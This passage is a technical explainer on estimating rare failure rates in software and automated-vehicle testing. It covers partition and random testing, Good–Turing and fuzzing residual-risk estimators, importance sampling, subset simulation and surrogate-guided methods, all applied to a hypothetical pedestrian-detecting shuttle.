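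Hamlet and Taylor compared partition testing with the same number of tests drawn at random from expected use. As with the cells of the operational profile, $w_i$ is the operational weight of class $i$ and $p_i$ its failure probability. With $n$ tests in total and $n_i$ in class $i$, the chances of finding at least one failure are

$$1-(1-P_{\text{fail}})^n \quad\text{for random tests}, \qquad 1-\prod_i (1-p_i)^{n_i} \quad\text{for partition tests.}$$

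They simulated many combinations of weights and failure probabilities, starting with a case published by Duran and Ntafos. In that case, 25 tests, one per class, found a failure 75% of the time, while 25 random tests did so 66% of the time. Duran and Ntafos had calculated that 32 random tests would do as well as one test per class. Making the classes more homogeneous changed little. Partition testing had a larger advantage when the classes with high failure probabilities were also rare in use, but random testing was still at least 77% as effective as partition testing.

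Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partitions help by directing more tests to places where failures are likely, so the tester must know or suspect where those places are. They still considered partition testing essential for finding faults, and the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to appear in random tests. But they objected to treating a set of passed partition tests as evidence of reliability. Once developers have repaired the faults a partition was designed to expose, passing the same tests again gives little information about other faults.

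Partitions can contribute to confidence if the tester knows the operational weights. Suppose each class receives a share of the tests equal to its weight, drawn at random within the class. The chance that all tests pass is then

$$\prod_i (1-p_i)^{n w_i} \;\leq\; \Big(1-\sum_i w_i p_i\Big)^{n} = (1-P_{\text{fail}})^n$$

because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. These tests are therefore at least as likely to find a failure as purely random ones, and the zero-failure rule still applies. But the two sides are equal when all classes have the same failure probability, so in the worst case the shuttle operator still needs 300,000 tests.

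Known weights can save more tests when other evidence covers some of the classes. Suppose engineers can prove that the shuttle's emergency brake always prevents a collision when the pedestrian steps out more than 25 metres ahead, and suppose these encounters make up 90% of the total. The other 10% may then have a failure probability of up to 1 in 10,000 without exceeding the operator's limit. Showing this takes about 30,000 clean encounters from that 10%, a tenth of the original number. This saving depends on a reliable estimate of the weights. If the true share is 20% instead of 10%, the same tests support only a limit twice as high as the operator's.

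### Whether Pareto search covers the failure region

NSGA-II, the genetic search described earlier, looks for the Pareto front, the set of scenarios with optimal trade-offs between the scores. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that this aim is unsuitable for mapping where a system fails.

Their argument is that the Pareto front has fewer dimensions than the set of failures can have. Each shuttle run has two scores, smallest gap and speed, so it is a point in a plane. If the oracle counts any gap below one metre while the shuttle is moving, the failures fill a two-dimensional area of that plane, while the Pareto front can only be a curve or a set of points. A run with a gap of 0.8 metres at 5 km/h is a failure, but a run with a gap of 0.6 metres at 9 km/h dominates it, so the search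 tends to discard it, even though the two failures could have different causes. In general, with $m$ scores the front has at most $m-1$ dimensions, while the failures can fill all $m$. Sorokin and colleagues make the same argument for the search domain, provided that no parameter or score is redundant.

To test the argument, they needed to know where the failures were. They ran the system on a regular grid covering the search domain and kept the failing points as a reference set $Z$. They then measured how well the set $A$ of failures found by a search covered $Z$, using a measure called Coverage Inverted Distance (CID):

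$$\text{CID}(A,Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\; \min_{a \in A}\, \lVert z - a\rVert$$

This metric is the average distance from each known failure to the nearest failure the search found, so lower is better. Finding a hundred failures in one region hardly improves the score if the search misses the failures in another.

One of the two systems was an industrial automated parking system, tested with a pedestrian stepping out from behind an object. The tests varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian set off. The reference grid had 15,625 points and took at least 43 hours to run, while each search used 2,000 tests. The other system was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Each search used 1,000 tests, altering the curves of a handwritten 5.

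Sorokin and colleagues compared random testing with NSGA-II, a diversified version of NSGA-II, and OMOPSO, a search modelled on the movement of swarms. The diversified version had an extra score for being far from earlier tests, and it replaced some of its weakest scenarios with random ones in every round. They ran each method ten times and used three definitions of failure for each system. These are the average CID values for parking:

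| Definition of failure | Grid points that fail | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II | OMOPSO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3.6% | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 | 0.073 |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 | 0.171 |
| Strict | 0.4% | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 | 0.272 |

Random testing had the best average in every row. Across both systems, it covered the failures significantly better than NSGA-II and OMOPSO in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the remaining difference was not significant. Diversification closed about half the gap between NSGA-II and random testing, but diversified NSGA-II was still significantly worse than random testing for four of the six definitions and not significantly different for the other two.

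NSGA-II did find far more failures than random testing. In one parking run with the loose definition, it found 429 and random testing found 89, but NSGA-II's failures were clustered together and left much of the failing area uncovered. It also found its first failure in fewer rounds. The search is therefore still the better choice for finding a failure quickly, but the failures it finds don't show the full extent of the failing area.

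The experiments counted every failure found during the search, not just those on the final front as in the theoretical argument. This favored NSGA-II, which makes the result more convincing for these two systems. The result may not hold for much smaller failure regions. Even under the strict parking definition, 0.4% of the grid failed, so 2,000 random tests would hit about eight failures, and random testing's advantage over NSGA-II was no longer statistically significant. For the shuttle's slow walkers, 2,000 tests spread evenly over the domain have only an 18% chance of hitting the failure region.

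The reference grid can also miss a failure region that fits between its points. That region is then absent from $Z$, so overlooking it does not worsen a method's CID score. CID also gives all failing points equal weight, however rarely they occur in traffic. Because the grid needs far more tests than the searches, CID is useful for comparing methods on small problems but not for deciding whether a particular shuttle has had enough testing.

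Other comparisons have measured how varied the failures are, without a reference set, and their results conflict. Sorokin and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Baidu's Apollo in which a genetic search produced more varied failures than random testing, and a 2023 study of lane keeping in which random testing produced more varied tests than NSGA-II. *SimFusion*, also with Sorokin as first author, still used NSGA-II in 2026, but to maximise the number of confirmed failures rather than to cover the failing area.

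### Estimating the chance of a new type of failure

Coverage measures need a list or grid of what there is to reach. Good–Turing estimation works without one, using the rare events in the test results to estimate how much is still unseen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

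Suppose the operator runs 10,000 independent tests drawn from the operational profile and sorts the failures into types by cause. Twelve types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next test shows a new type is

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{10{,}000} = 0.12\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen once and $n$ is the number of tests. To see why, remove any one of the 10,000 tests and check whether it showed a type that is absent from the other 9,999. If each test shows at most one type, this is true of exactly 12 tests. A new test should therefore bring something new about 12 times in 10,000.

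If the developers repaired every known failure type without causing new faults, 0.12% would also be an estimate of the shuttle's remaining failure probability. That is 120 times the operator's limit. The estimate depends on how the operator defines a type, because splitting failures into finer categories produces more types that appear only once.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposed treating software testing as a search for species, which gives testers access to methods that ecologists use for incomplete surveys. Some of these methods predict what further tests would find. Let $f_2$ be the number of types seen exactly twice. The estimated number of unseen types is then $\hat f_0 = f_1^2/(2f_2)$. Each of them has an estimated chance of $r = f_1/(f_1 + n\hat f_0)$ of appearing in any one test. After $m$ more tests, the chance of finding a new type should therefore fall to

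$$\frac{f_1}{n}\,(1-r)^{m+1}$$

If six types appeared twice, the operator can expect about 12 unseen types. Another 10,000 tests should reveal seven or eight of them and reduce the chance of a new type from 0.12% to about 0.04%.

The formula is unhelpful when testing has found no failures, because $f_1$ and the estimate are then both zero. Böhme instead counts all kinds of behaviour, such as each branch of the code that a test runs. The discovery probability is the chance that the next test shows any new behaviour. If every undiscovered failure would involve a new behaviour, this probability is an upper limit on the chance of finding a failure. Counting branches works less well for a neural network, which can run the same code whether it detects a pedestrian or misses one. The shuttle's testers would need another definition of behaviour, and a poor choice could put dangerous cases in the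 same category as safe ones.

### How a search breaks the estimate

Good–Turing estimation assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution. A search violates this assumption by using earlier results to choose later tests. The resulting error is called adaptive bias.

If a search finds one of the 12 rare types and runs 50 variations of it, most of which fail in the same way, that type no longer counts as seen once. If the search does this for all 12, $f_1$ falls to zero, and so does the estimate, even if many types remain undiscovered. A search that avoids types it has already found makes the estimate too high, because it produces a long list of types that each appear once. In both cases, the estimate also describes the next search test, but the operator needs to know what the next pedestrian will do.

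Most research on this problem concerns greybox fuzzing. A fuzzer tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A greybox fuzzer saves each input that reaches new code as a seed and creates later inputs by altering the seeds. In *STADS*, Böhme tested the estimates on six programs with a fuzzer of this kind and judged them reasonably accurate despite adaptive bias. Three years later, however, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates were systematically and substantially too low, because the chance of discovering a particular error grows as the fuzzer adds seeds. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached an acceptable level might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer.

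Böhme had already suggested in *Assurance in Software Testing* that testers could measure the bias during testing by comparing each prediction with what the following tests found. He also pointed to corrections that ecologists use when they concentrate a survey around places where they have found rare species. The 2021 study introduced two types of estimator. Reset estimators count only what has happened since the fuzzer saved a recent seed, because the distribution of its tests stays the same between new seeds. Mean Local estimators make a separate estimate for each seed and average them according to how often the fuzzer uses each one.

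In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested both types of estimator again on eight programs. The Reset estimator was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average, and the Mean Local estimator was too high by a factor of about 70. An overestimate is safer, but a tester relying on one 70 times too high could keep working long after the risk had become acceptable. The study measured these errors on ordinary software, and a search in a driving simulator chooses tests differently. A shuttle operator would therefore do better to draw a fresh set of independent tests for the estimate and use the search only to find faults.

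### Counting behaviours that appear together

Lee and Böhme's main contribution addresses a different error, which also affects independent tests. When a test enters an unexplored part of a program, it may run a thousand pieces of code for the first time, and the standard method counts each piece separately. In an example they constructed, the 100th test does this and raises the number of pieces seen once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 tests gives an estimated probability of 10.21, although no probability can exceed 1.

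Their dependency-aware estimator instead counts the tests that contain at least one piece of code seen nowhere else. In the example there are three such tests, so the estimate is 3%. For the main experiments, they turned off the fuzzer's learning so that its tests were independent, and tested eight programs for 24 hours, 20 times each. To find the true discovery probability at any moment, they ran as many further tests again and counted how many reached new code. They then compared when each estimator would have told a tester to stop:

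| Program and target | Target actually reached | Standard estimate | Dependency-aware estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, 1 in 1,000 | 6 minutes | 356 minutes | 7 minutes |
| FreeType, 1 in 10,000 | 93 minutes | 355 minutes | 92 minutes |
| libpng, 1 in 100,000 | 16 minutes | 23 minutes | 19 minutes |
| libpcap, 1 in 100 million | 2 minutes | 781 minutes | 567 minutes |

The new estimator wasted about a seventh as much testing time overall, though it helped little with libpcap. It was less accurate at predicting failures. In four programs with real bugs, the discovery probability was roughly 40 to 350 times the chance of finding a new bug, because most newly reached code contains no bugs. The standard estimate was roughly 125 to 3,600 times too high.

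The same dependence could arise in driving, where one unusual encounter can trigger a new detection error, a new planned path and a new braking response at once. Counting that encounter once would make sense too. But this study tested databases, image libraries and similar software, so the method's accuracy for a learned driving system is unknown.

### Letting users do the sampling

When a fuzzer chooses the tests, the estimate describes what that fuzzer would find next. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same fraction $f_1/n$ to reports from people trying out software before its release. Because users choose what to do with the software, common situations appear often in the reports, and the developer doesn't need a separate operational profile. The method needs a record of every encounter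 with a defect, so a typical bug list, which has one entry per defect, isn't enough.

If $n$ counts only defect reports, the result is the chance that the next report describes a new defect. To estimate the chance per encounter, the shuttle operator would also have to count all the uneventful encounters. The operator would have to use near misses or interventions by a safety driver instead of collisions, since waiting for 12 different types of collision on a public street is unacceptable.

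The estimate that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound is one only on average. They tested it on invented populations of defects, including one with 20 equally likely defects and 25 encounters per sample. In that test, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. A developer has just one sample, so the estimate could easily be too low.

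With 100 encounters per sample, the estimate was high enough in 89% of samples, but in roughly that share of samples all 20 defects had already appeared, so the true value was zero. If a sample missed one defect, the true value was 5%, and the estimate would have needed five defects seen exactly once to match it. Samples averaged 0.6 such defects, so the estimate was too low in almost every sample that missed a defect.

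The estimate also applies only to the version that people used. If a common fault stops users from reaching a feature, fixing that fault can expose them to others that the earlier reports could not have included. The study used no data from real software or a learned system.

### Deciding when to stop

In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much testing was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable, and the company said it relied mostly on experience to decide when to stop.

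One alternative is to stop testing when it becomes unproductive. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of stopping when a fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. Such a rule can save money, but a low rate of discovery may only mean the fuzzer is stuck.

The tester can also stop when the estimated discovery probability falls below a target. The smallest nonzero value of $f_1/n$ is $1/n$, so Lee and Böhme set $f_1$ to one when nothing has been seen exactly once. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 then takes at least 100,000 tests, but reaching it does not give 95% confidence, which takes 300,000 under the zero-failure rule. If the tester checks the estimate after every test and stops the first time it meets the target, the estimate will often be too low by chance. Fixing the number of tests in advance avoids this.

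A tester who knows which regions to look for can calculate how many tests are needed. Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, do this for mathematical models of systems such as network protocols. They identify the regions where each requirement may fail, then calculate how many independent random tests will make the expected number of undiscovered violations small. If region $j$ has probability $q_j$, then $k$ tests all miss it with probability $(1-q_j)^k$, and adding these values over all regions gives the expected number of regions missed.

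The shuttle's two regions have probabilities of 3 in 100,000 for slow walkers and 1 in a million for sprinters. After 100,000 random encounters, the expected number of regions missed is 0.95, almost all of it from the sprinters. Reducing that number to 0.05 takes about three million encounters. The calculation requires both regions to be listed with known probabilities. A region that nobody has identified adds nothing to the sum, so the tester could stop as planned without having looked for it.

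## Estimating a failure rate from directed tests

The results of a search such as NSGA-II don't give a failure rate, because nobody can calculate how likely the algorithm was to run each test. If testers instead draw dangerous encounters from a distribution with a known formula, they can calculate this probability and use it to correct for running dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real driving. They can then estimate the collision rate from thousands of simulations instead of millions.

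### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws tests from a distribution $q(x)$ that favours failures, then weights each result by how common the encounter is in traffic. The method follows from the definition of the failure probability, after multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int_D I(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int_D I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The last integral is the average of $I(x)\,p(x)/q(x)$ over encounters drawn from $q$. The operator can therefore draw $n$ encounters from $q$, simulate them, and compute

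$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The weight of a test $x$ is $p(x)/q(x)$. If $q$ produces an encounter 1,000 times as often as the operational profile $p$ does, a collision in that encounter counts as a thousandth of a collision.

The formula holds only if $q(x)$ is positive wherever a failure can occur in operation. It may be zero for encounters in which the shuttle never fails, since these add nothing to the integral. But the operator has to choose $q$ before knowing where all the failures are.

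Suppose searches and repairs have left one known trouble spot. Region A contains every encounter in which someone steps out less than 8 metres ahead, and the profile gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. The operator draws 10,000 tests from the profile restricted to A, and 400 of them end in a collision. Inside A, $q$ is 10,000 times as high as $p$, so every test has a weight of $10^{-4}$:

$$\hat P = \frac{400 \times 10^{-4}}{10{,}000} = 4.0 \times 10^{-6}$$

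The collision rate within A is 4%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96 / 10{,}000}$, or about 0.2 percentage points. This gives a 95% interval for the failure probability of about $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4.4 \times 10^{-6}$.

Plain random testing would need about 104 million encounters to reach the same relative precision, because only 4 in a million would end in a collision. At 30 seconds per test, that would take 99 years on one machine, while the 10,000 tests in A take three and a half days. The whole interval lies below the operator's limit of $10^{-5}$. A shuttle with a failure probability of 4 in a million would have a 30% chance of completing 300,000 random encounters without a collision.

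The operator has to set the boundaries of A before running the 10,000 tests, because redrawing them around the observed collisions would invalidate the interval. Any error in the profile's figure of 1 in 10,000 also carries over into the estimate.

More seriously, these tests contain no information about encounters outside A, where $q$ is zero. If this version of the shuttle still fails to see the slow walkers from the care home, its true failure probability is $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$. Another million tests in A would narrow the interval around $4 \times 10^{-6}$ but would not reveal that this estimate is too low.

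### Choosing where to sample

The ideal sampling distribution is $q^*(x) = I(x)\,p(x)/P_{\text{fail}}$, the same density that DiFS is designed to sample from. Every test drawn from it would fail and have a weight of exactly $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single test would give the failure rate. Testers can't use this distribution directly because its formula contains $P_{\text{fail}}$, the quantity they are estimating, but they can try to approximate it.

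Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, used the cross-entropy method to choose the distribution from which to draw tests. The method starts with a family of simple distributions, such as exponential distributions with different means. It simulates a batch of tests drawn from one member of the family, computes a weighted average of the tests that failed, and uses that average to choose the next member. After several rounds, most tests fall where failures are possible and relatively likely.

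In the study, another car cuts in ahead of an automated one. Three variables describe the moment of the lane change: the other car's speed, the distance to it, and the time until the two would collide if neither changed speed. Their distributions came from 173,692 lane changes in which the gap was closing, out of 403,581 recorded by instrumented cars in Michigan. The automated car was a set of equations for cruise control and emergency braking, with no learned components. Its braking was loosely based on a 2011 Volvo.

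The researchers checked their weighted estimates against direct simulation. For conflicts, in which the automated car came within about 9 metres behind the other car, both methods converged on the same rate. Importance sampling needed 364 simulations to estimate that rate to within 20% at 80% confidence, and direct simulation needed 5,900.

That is a 16-fold saving, but the study reports speed-ups of about 2,000 to 20,000 because it compares miles driven. Its count includes the 7.6 miles that a real driver covers on average between such lane changes, which the simulation skips. For conflicts, the reported speed-up is 2,770. Importance sampling accounts for a factor of 16, and the skipped driving accounts for most of the rest. The speed-up was larger for rarer events, at 11,700 for crashes and 18,600 for injuries.

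The cross-entropy method adapts only to failures already found, so on the shuttle it could concentrate on region A and never sample the slow walkers. Mixing in some random tests from the profile makes $q$ positive wherever $p$ is. Suppose the operator draws 9,000 tests from A and 1,000 from the whole profile. Outside A, $q(x)$ is then a tenth of $p(x)$, so a collision there has a weight of 10 and adds $10/10{,}000 = 10^{-3}$ to the estimate.

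The 1,000 random tests have a 3% chance of including a slow walker. In the other 97% of cases, the operator gets an estimate near $4 \times 10^{-6}$, about an eighth of the true value. In the remaining 3%, the estimate is at least $10^{-3}$, about 30 times the true value. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but the operator runs the procedure only once and is unlikely to get a result close to the true value.

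### Subset simulation

Importance sampling works well only if the tester can find a good $q$. Subset simulation approaches rare failures in stages instead. It defines a series of nested events $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_T$, each contained in the one before, with $F_T$ being failure itself. For the shuttle, these could be encounters with a smallest gap below 12 metres, then below 7 metres, and so on down to contact. Every collision belongs to all of these events, so

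$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_T \mid F_{T-1})$$

Each factor is the chance of reaching the next event given that the encounter has reached the current one. If each is around 10%, a thousand tests are enough to estimate it reasonably well. The shuttle operator would proceed as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 encounters from the profile, simulate them, and record the smallest gap in each.
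2. Set the first threshold so that the closest 10% of encounters fall below it.
3. Use those 100 encounters as seeds, and generate nine more from each with Markov chain Monte Carlo. This technique makes a small random change to an encounter and accepts or rejects it by a rule that preserves the proportions of the profile. If the changed encounter has a gap above the threshold, the chain repeats the previous one.
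4. Set the next threshold at the closest 10% of the resulting 1,000 encounters, and repeat until at least 10% of them end in contact.

*Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) uses the same arrangement of seeds and chains to estimate how often a power grid becomes unstable. For the shuttle, the results might look like this:

| Encounters drawn from | Next threshold | Share that reach it | Product so far |
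|---|---|---|---|
| The whole profile | 12 m | 10% | $10^{-1}$ |
| Gaps below 12 m | 7 m | 10% | $10^{-2}$ |
| Gaps below 7 m | 4 m | 10% | $10^{-3}$ |
| Gaps below 4 m | 2 m | 10% | $10^{-4}$ |
| Gaps below 2 m | 0.8 m | 10% | $10^{-5}$ |
| Gaps below 0.8 m | contact | 40% | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The operator reuses the seeds, so the total is about 5,500 simulations. If the encounters at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 22% of the estimate. Plain random testing would need about 5.4 million runs to reach the same precision.

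In practice the error is larger, because each new encounter is a slightly altered copy of an earlier one. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) identifies this dependence as a drawback of the method and warns that too few samples per level can make the result substantially wrong. An error at one level also carries through to the final product.

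*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that thresholds spaced too far apart recreate the original problem of estimating a rare event within one level, while thresholds spaced too closely require many levels. *SCARCE* (2026) states that the product of the conditional probabilities equals the failure probability only if the last threshold is the failure itself. If the operator stopped at gaps below 0.8 metres, the result of $10^{-5}$ would be a near-miss rate.

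Subset simulation can also lose a whole failure region at an early level. When the shuttle detects a slow walker, it stops with plenty of room, so the encounters surrounding the slow-walker failures have large gaps, and the first threshold removes them. There is a 3% chance that the shuttle hits a slow walker in at least one of the first 1,000 encounters. If it doesn't, the later levels will concentrate on people who step out close ahead.

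Helal and Elvira describe a related problem in a version of subset simulation that uses importance sampling at each level. This version centres the next sampling distribution on the single best sample, so it can converge on one type of failure and undersample the others. Their method keeps several sampling distributions and reuses the samples from all levels in the final estimate. This helps preserve the different types of failure it has already found.

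### Letting a surrogate choose the tests

A surrogate model can help the operator choose a good $q$ by identifying which encounters to sample more often. Wrong predictions from the surrogate make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the outcomes come from real simulations, the operator weights them correctly, and $q$ still covers every failure.

Calculating the rate from the surrogate alone is much riskier. The surrogate described earlier flagged 10,000 of a million random encounters, but these included only one of the 31 collisions. Counting every flag as a collision would give a rate of 1%, more than 300 times too high. Simulating the flagged encounters and assuming that the others were safe would give one in a million, 31 times too low. Running the surrogate on a billion more encounters would reduce the sampling noise in these estimates but wouldn't correct either error.

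The correct rate is the surrogate's rate plus a correction for its mistakes. Here, subtracting the false alarms and adding the missed collisions gives $10{,}000 - 9{,}999 + 30 = 31$. In practice, the operator would estimate both corrections from a weighted sample of real simulations. The sample must include encounters the surrogate cleared, because the missed collisions are among them.

Bayesian safety validation, which Moss and colleagues applied to the runway detector, builds on Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimisation, in which a model of past results helps to choose the next test. It aims to estimate the failure probability from as few tests as possible while mapping all the failure regions and covering the whole range of inputs. The tests have to be divided among these aims. A modest number can be enough when only the detector's two inputs vary, but this becomes harder as inputs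 are added. An assessor should also check whether the final estimate averages the model's predictions or weights the outcomes of real runs, since only real outcomes can correct for a failure that the model wrongly predicted as a pass.

Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, try to use every simulation for both purposes. Their method starts with a few random runs and fits a Gaussian process as the surrogate, which gives each possible input a probability of failure. It multiplies a slightly softened version of that probability by the profile to get $q$. It also draws a gradually shrinking share of tests from the profile itself, in case the surrogate is wrong about some inputs. The method simulates a small batch from this mixture, refits the surrogate and repeats. The final estimate is the surrogate's predicted failure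 rate, averaged over a very large sample, plus a correction from the simulation runs.

The method did well on four test problems with two to five inputs, none of them involving a vehicle. One was a rotating shaft that could fail by yielding or twisting too far. Direct simulation gave a failure probability of $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$, and the method's estimate was close with fewer than 100 runs. On an artificial function with four separate failure regions, the five initial runs missed three of the regions, but the method had found all four after 45 runs.

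However, the correction may contribute less than it appears to. In Renganathan and Booth's formula, the Gaussian process surrogate passes exactly through every result it was trained on. The correction uses those same results, so it is zero, apart from the effect of any small noise term that the software adds, and the estimate comes from the surrogate alone. The good results are therefore evidence that a Gaussian process can learn these smooth functions, but not that real runs would correct it on a function it learns badly.

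The proof that the weighted estimate is unbiased also treats the sampling distributions as fixed, although earlier results shape the later distributions. This is another form of adaptive bias. On the function with four failure regions, a version that used only weighted real runs consistently underestimated the failure rate.

The operator can avoid both problems by fixing the surrogate and $q$, then running new simulations for the estimate, although the training runs then don't count towards it. Renganathan and Booth included this two-stage approach in their comparison, and with a few hundred runs in total it was inaccurate however they divided the runs between the stages. The approach suits the shuttle better because a simulation takes 30 seconds, so the operator can run thousands of new ones.

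Dietrich and colleagues tested a method of this kind on a simple model of adaptive cruise control, where a car must brake to avoid the one ahead. They chose starting positions that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that could brake at only 3 m/s². Direct simulation with 100 million samples gave a failure probability of 0.845%. The weighted estimate reached this value quickly, while a standard method for bounding failure probabilities gave much more variable results. In another example, with a quadrotor, the failure region predicted by the Gaussian process left out some real failures. Sampling only inside that region would have violated the condition on $q$.

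### From one manoeuvre to whole traffic

In the lane-change study, the simulation draws its random variables once, at the start, but real traffic keeps changing and other drivers react to the vehicle. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, partly addressed this by redrawing the acceleration of the car ahead at every moment. They based its behaviour on 163,332 recorded episodes of one car following another. As in the lane-change study, they tested a car described by equations. They report that tests became 300 to 100,000 times shorter than naturalistic driving.

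Repeated draws make the weights harder to control, because an encounter's weight is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose each draw has a weight of either 0.9 or 1.1, with equal probability. Over 100 draws, 10,000 weighted tests are equivalent to only about 3,700 unweighted ones, by the usual measure of effective sample size. Over 1,400 draws, they are equivalent to less than one, because a few huge weights dominate the sum.

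These methods can nevertheless be applied to whole driving systems. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a framework for testing a complete system, including learned perception and control, in simulated highway traffic. The framework models normal traffic behaviour with a base distribution and uses adaptive importance sampling to steer the tests towards accidents. This was 2 to 20 times faster than plain random simulation. That range is far below the headline numbers from 2016, but it includes the lane-change study's 16-fold saving in simulations, which is the fairer comparison.

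Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, trained an adversary to find changes in the surroundings that lead to failure. They tested the method in a small grid world, where a learned agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving lava. The agent failed about 4 times in 1,000. The method needed 552 episodes on average to estimate this rate, compared with 19,306 for random simulation. But its episodes were about four times as long, so random simulation took roughly nine times as many simulated steps.

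The tester can keep the weights under control by changing very few of the draws, because every unchanged draw has a weight of exactly 1. Traffic behaves naturally most of the time, and the tester makes another vehicle's dangerous manoeuvre more likely only at critical moments. In the example above, altering 10 draws instead of 1,400 would leave the 10,000 tests worth about 9,000.

The tester then has to know which moments are critical. A program could learn this by reinforcement learning, but crashes are so rare in normal traffic that it would almost never receive a useful signal. Feng and colleagues addressed this in *Nature* in 2023 with dense reinforcement learning. The method removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together, so that the signal from a crash passes directly back to the decisions that led to it.

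Yang, Bai and colleagues adapted the idea to a scenario in which an automated vehicle overtakes two others (*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, 2024). A test lasts up to 20 seconds and involves more than 1,400 variables. They identified the critical moments by using simple driving models as surrogates for the vehicle under test.

The choice of surrogate turned out to matter a great deal. When Yang and colleagues used a single surrogate that drove more cautiously than the tested vehicle, the weighted estimate never reached the crash rate found by direct simulation. The vehicle crashed in situations that the surrogate would have avoided, so the method rarely tested them. With three surrogates representing normal, aggressive and cautious driving, the estimates agreed with direct simulation for all three vehicles they tested. They then used dense reinforcement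 learning to tune the mix of surrogates to each vehicle. These are the average numbers of tests needed to reach the same precision:

| Vehicle under test | Direct simulation | Equal mix of surrogates | Tuned mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driving formula | 123 million | 4.5 million | 2.8 million |
| Same formula, recalibrated | 70 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Learned driving agent | 157 million | 5.7 million | 3.7 million |

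The savings range from 27-fold to 46-fold. The first vehicle was an easy case because one of the three surrogates was an exact copy of it. The learned agent is a better test, and the saving there was nearly as large. Even so, the tuned method needed millions of runs, which is practical for a simple traffic model but not for a detailed simulator that takes 30 seconds per test.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this approach to a full driving system, the open-source Autoware.Universe. The simulated vehicle drove laps of a test site in Michigan, through intersections and roundabouts, while other vehicles made dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do. Liu and colleagues used about 3,500 laps to estimate a rate of $3.01 \times 10^{-3}$ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles, which is about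 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

They also tested the vehicle in 14 standard scenarios, with more tests at the higher risk levels, and it passed six. These results are not weighted to reflect normal traffic, so they identify weaknesses but do not give a crash rate.

To validate their traffic model, Liu and colleagues ran it without the tested vehicle and compared its crash rate, 2.93 per million miles, with the 3.00 in official records. This is good evidence that the simulated drivers crash about as often as real ones, but it doesn't check the weighting. The researchers could have checked that by comparing the weighted estimate for Autoware with its crash rate in unmodified simulated traffic. Autoware crashed so often that about 33,000 simulated miles would have produced 100 crashes. For a vehicle as safe as a human driver, the same check would take about 33 million miles.

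### Objections from industry

Song and colleagues presented the 17 papers in their review to 21 practitioners at a car company. One of the papers combines subset simulation with Markov chain Monte Carlo to estimate how often a driving system fails while following other cars, using scenarios learned from real traffic. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques but found them difficult to scale up, and they considered the large number of scenario parameters a key limitation.

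They raised the same concern about the research as a whole. They said that even simple scenarios need many parameters, and that it was often unclear which ones a study had varied or how it had handled so many. This makes published speed-ups hard to apply elsewhere. A saving measured with three parameters is weak evidence for a similar saving at a junction with ten road users, each making new decisions several times a second.

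The practitioners also said that a statistical model of scenarios must capture complicated relationships between parameters. Importance sampling depends on such a model because every weight contains $p(x)$. Suppose 1% of pedestrians walk slowly and 1% step out close ahead. The two coincide in 1 encounter in 10,000 if they are independent, but in up to 1 in 100 if the same people do both. The weight of a collision in such an encounter could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100.

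A more practical obstacle is that many of the company's scenarios were recordings, which its tools could not freely search or modify. The company can use these recordings as random tests, but it can't draw new encounters from a chosen $q$ until it can turn the recordings into adjustable simulations.

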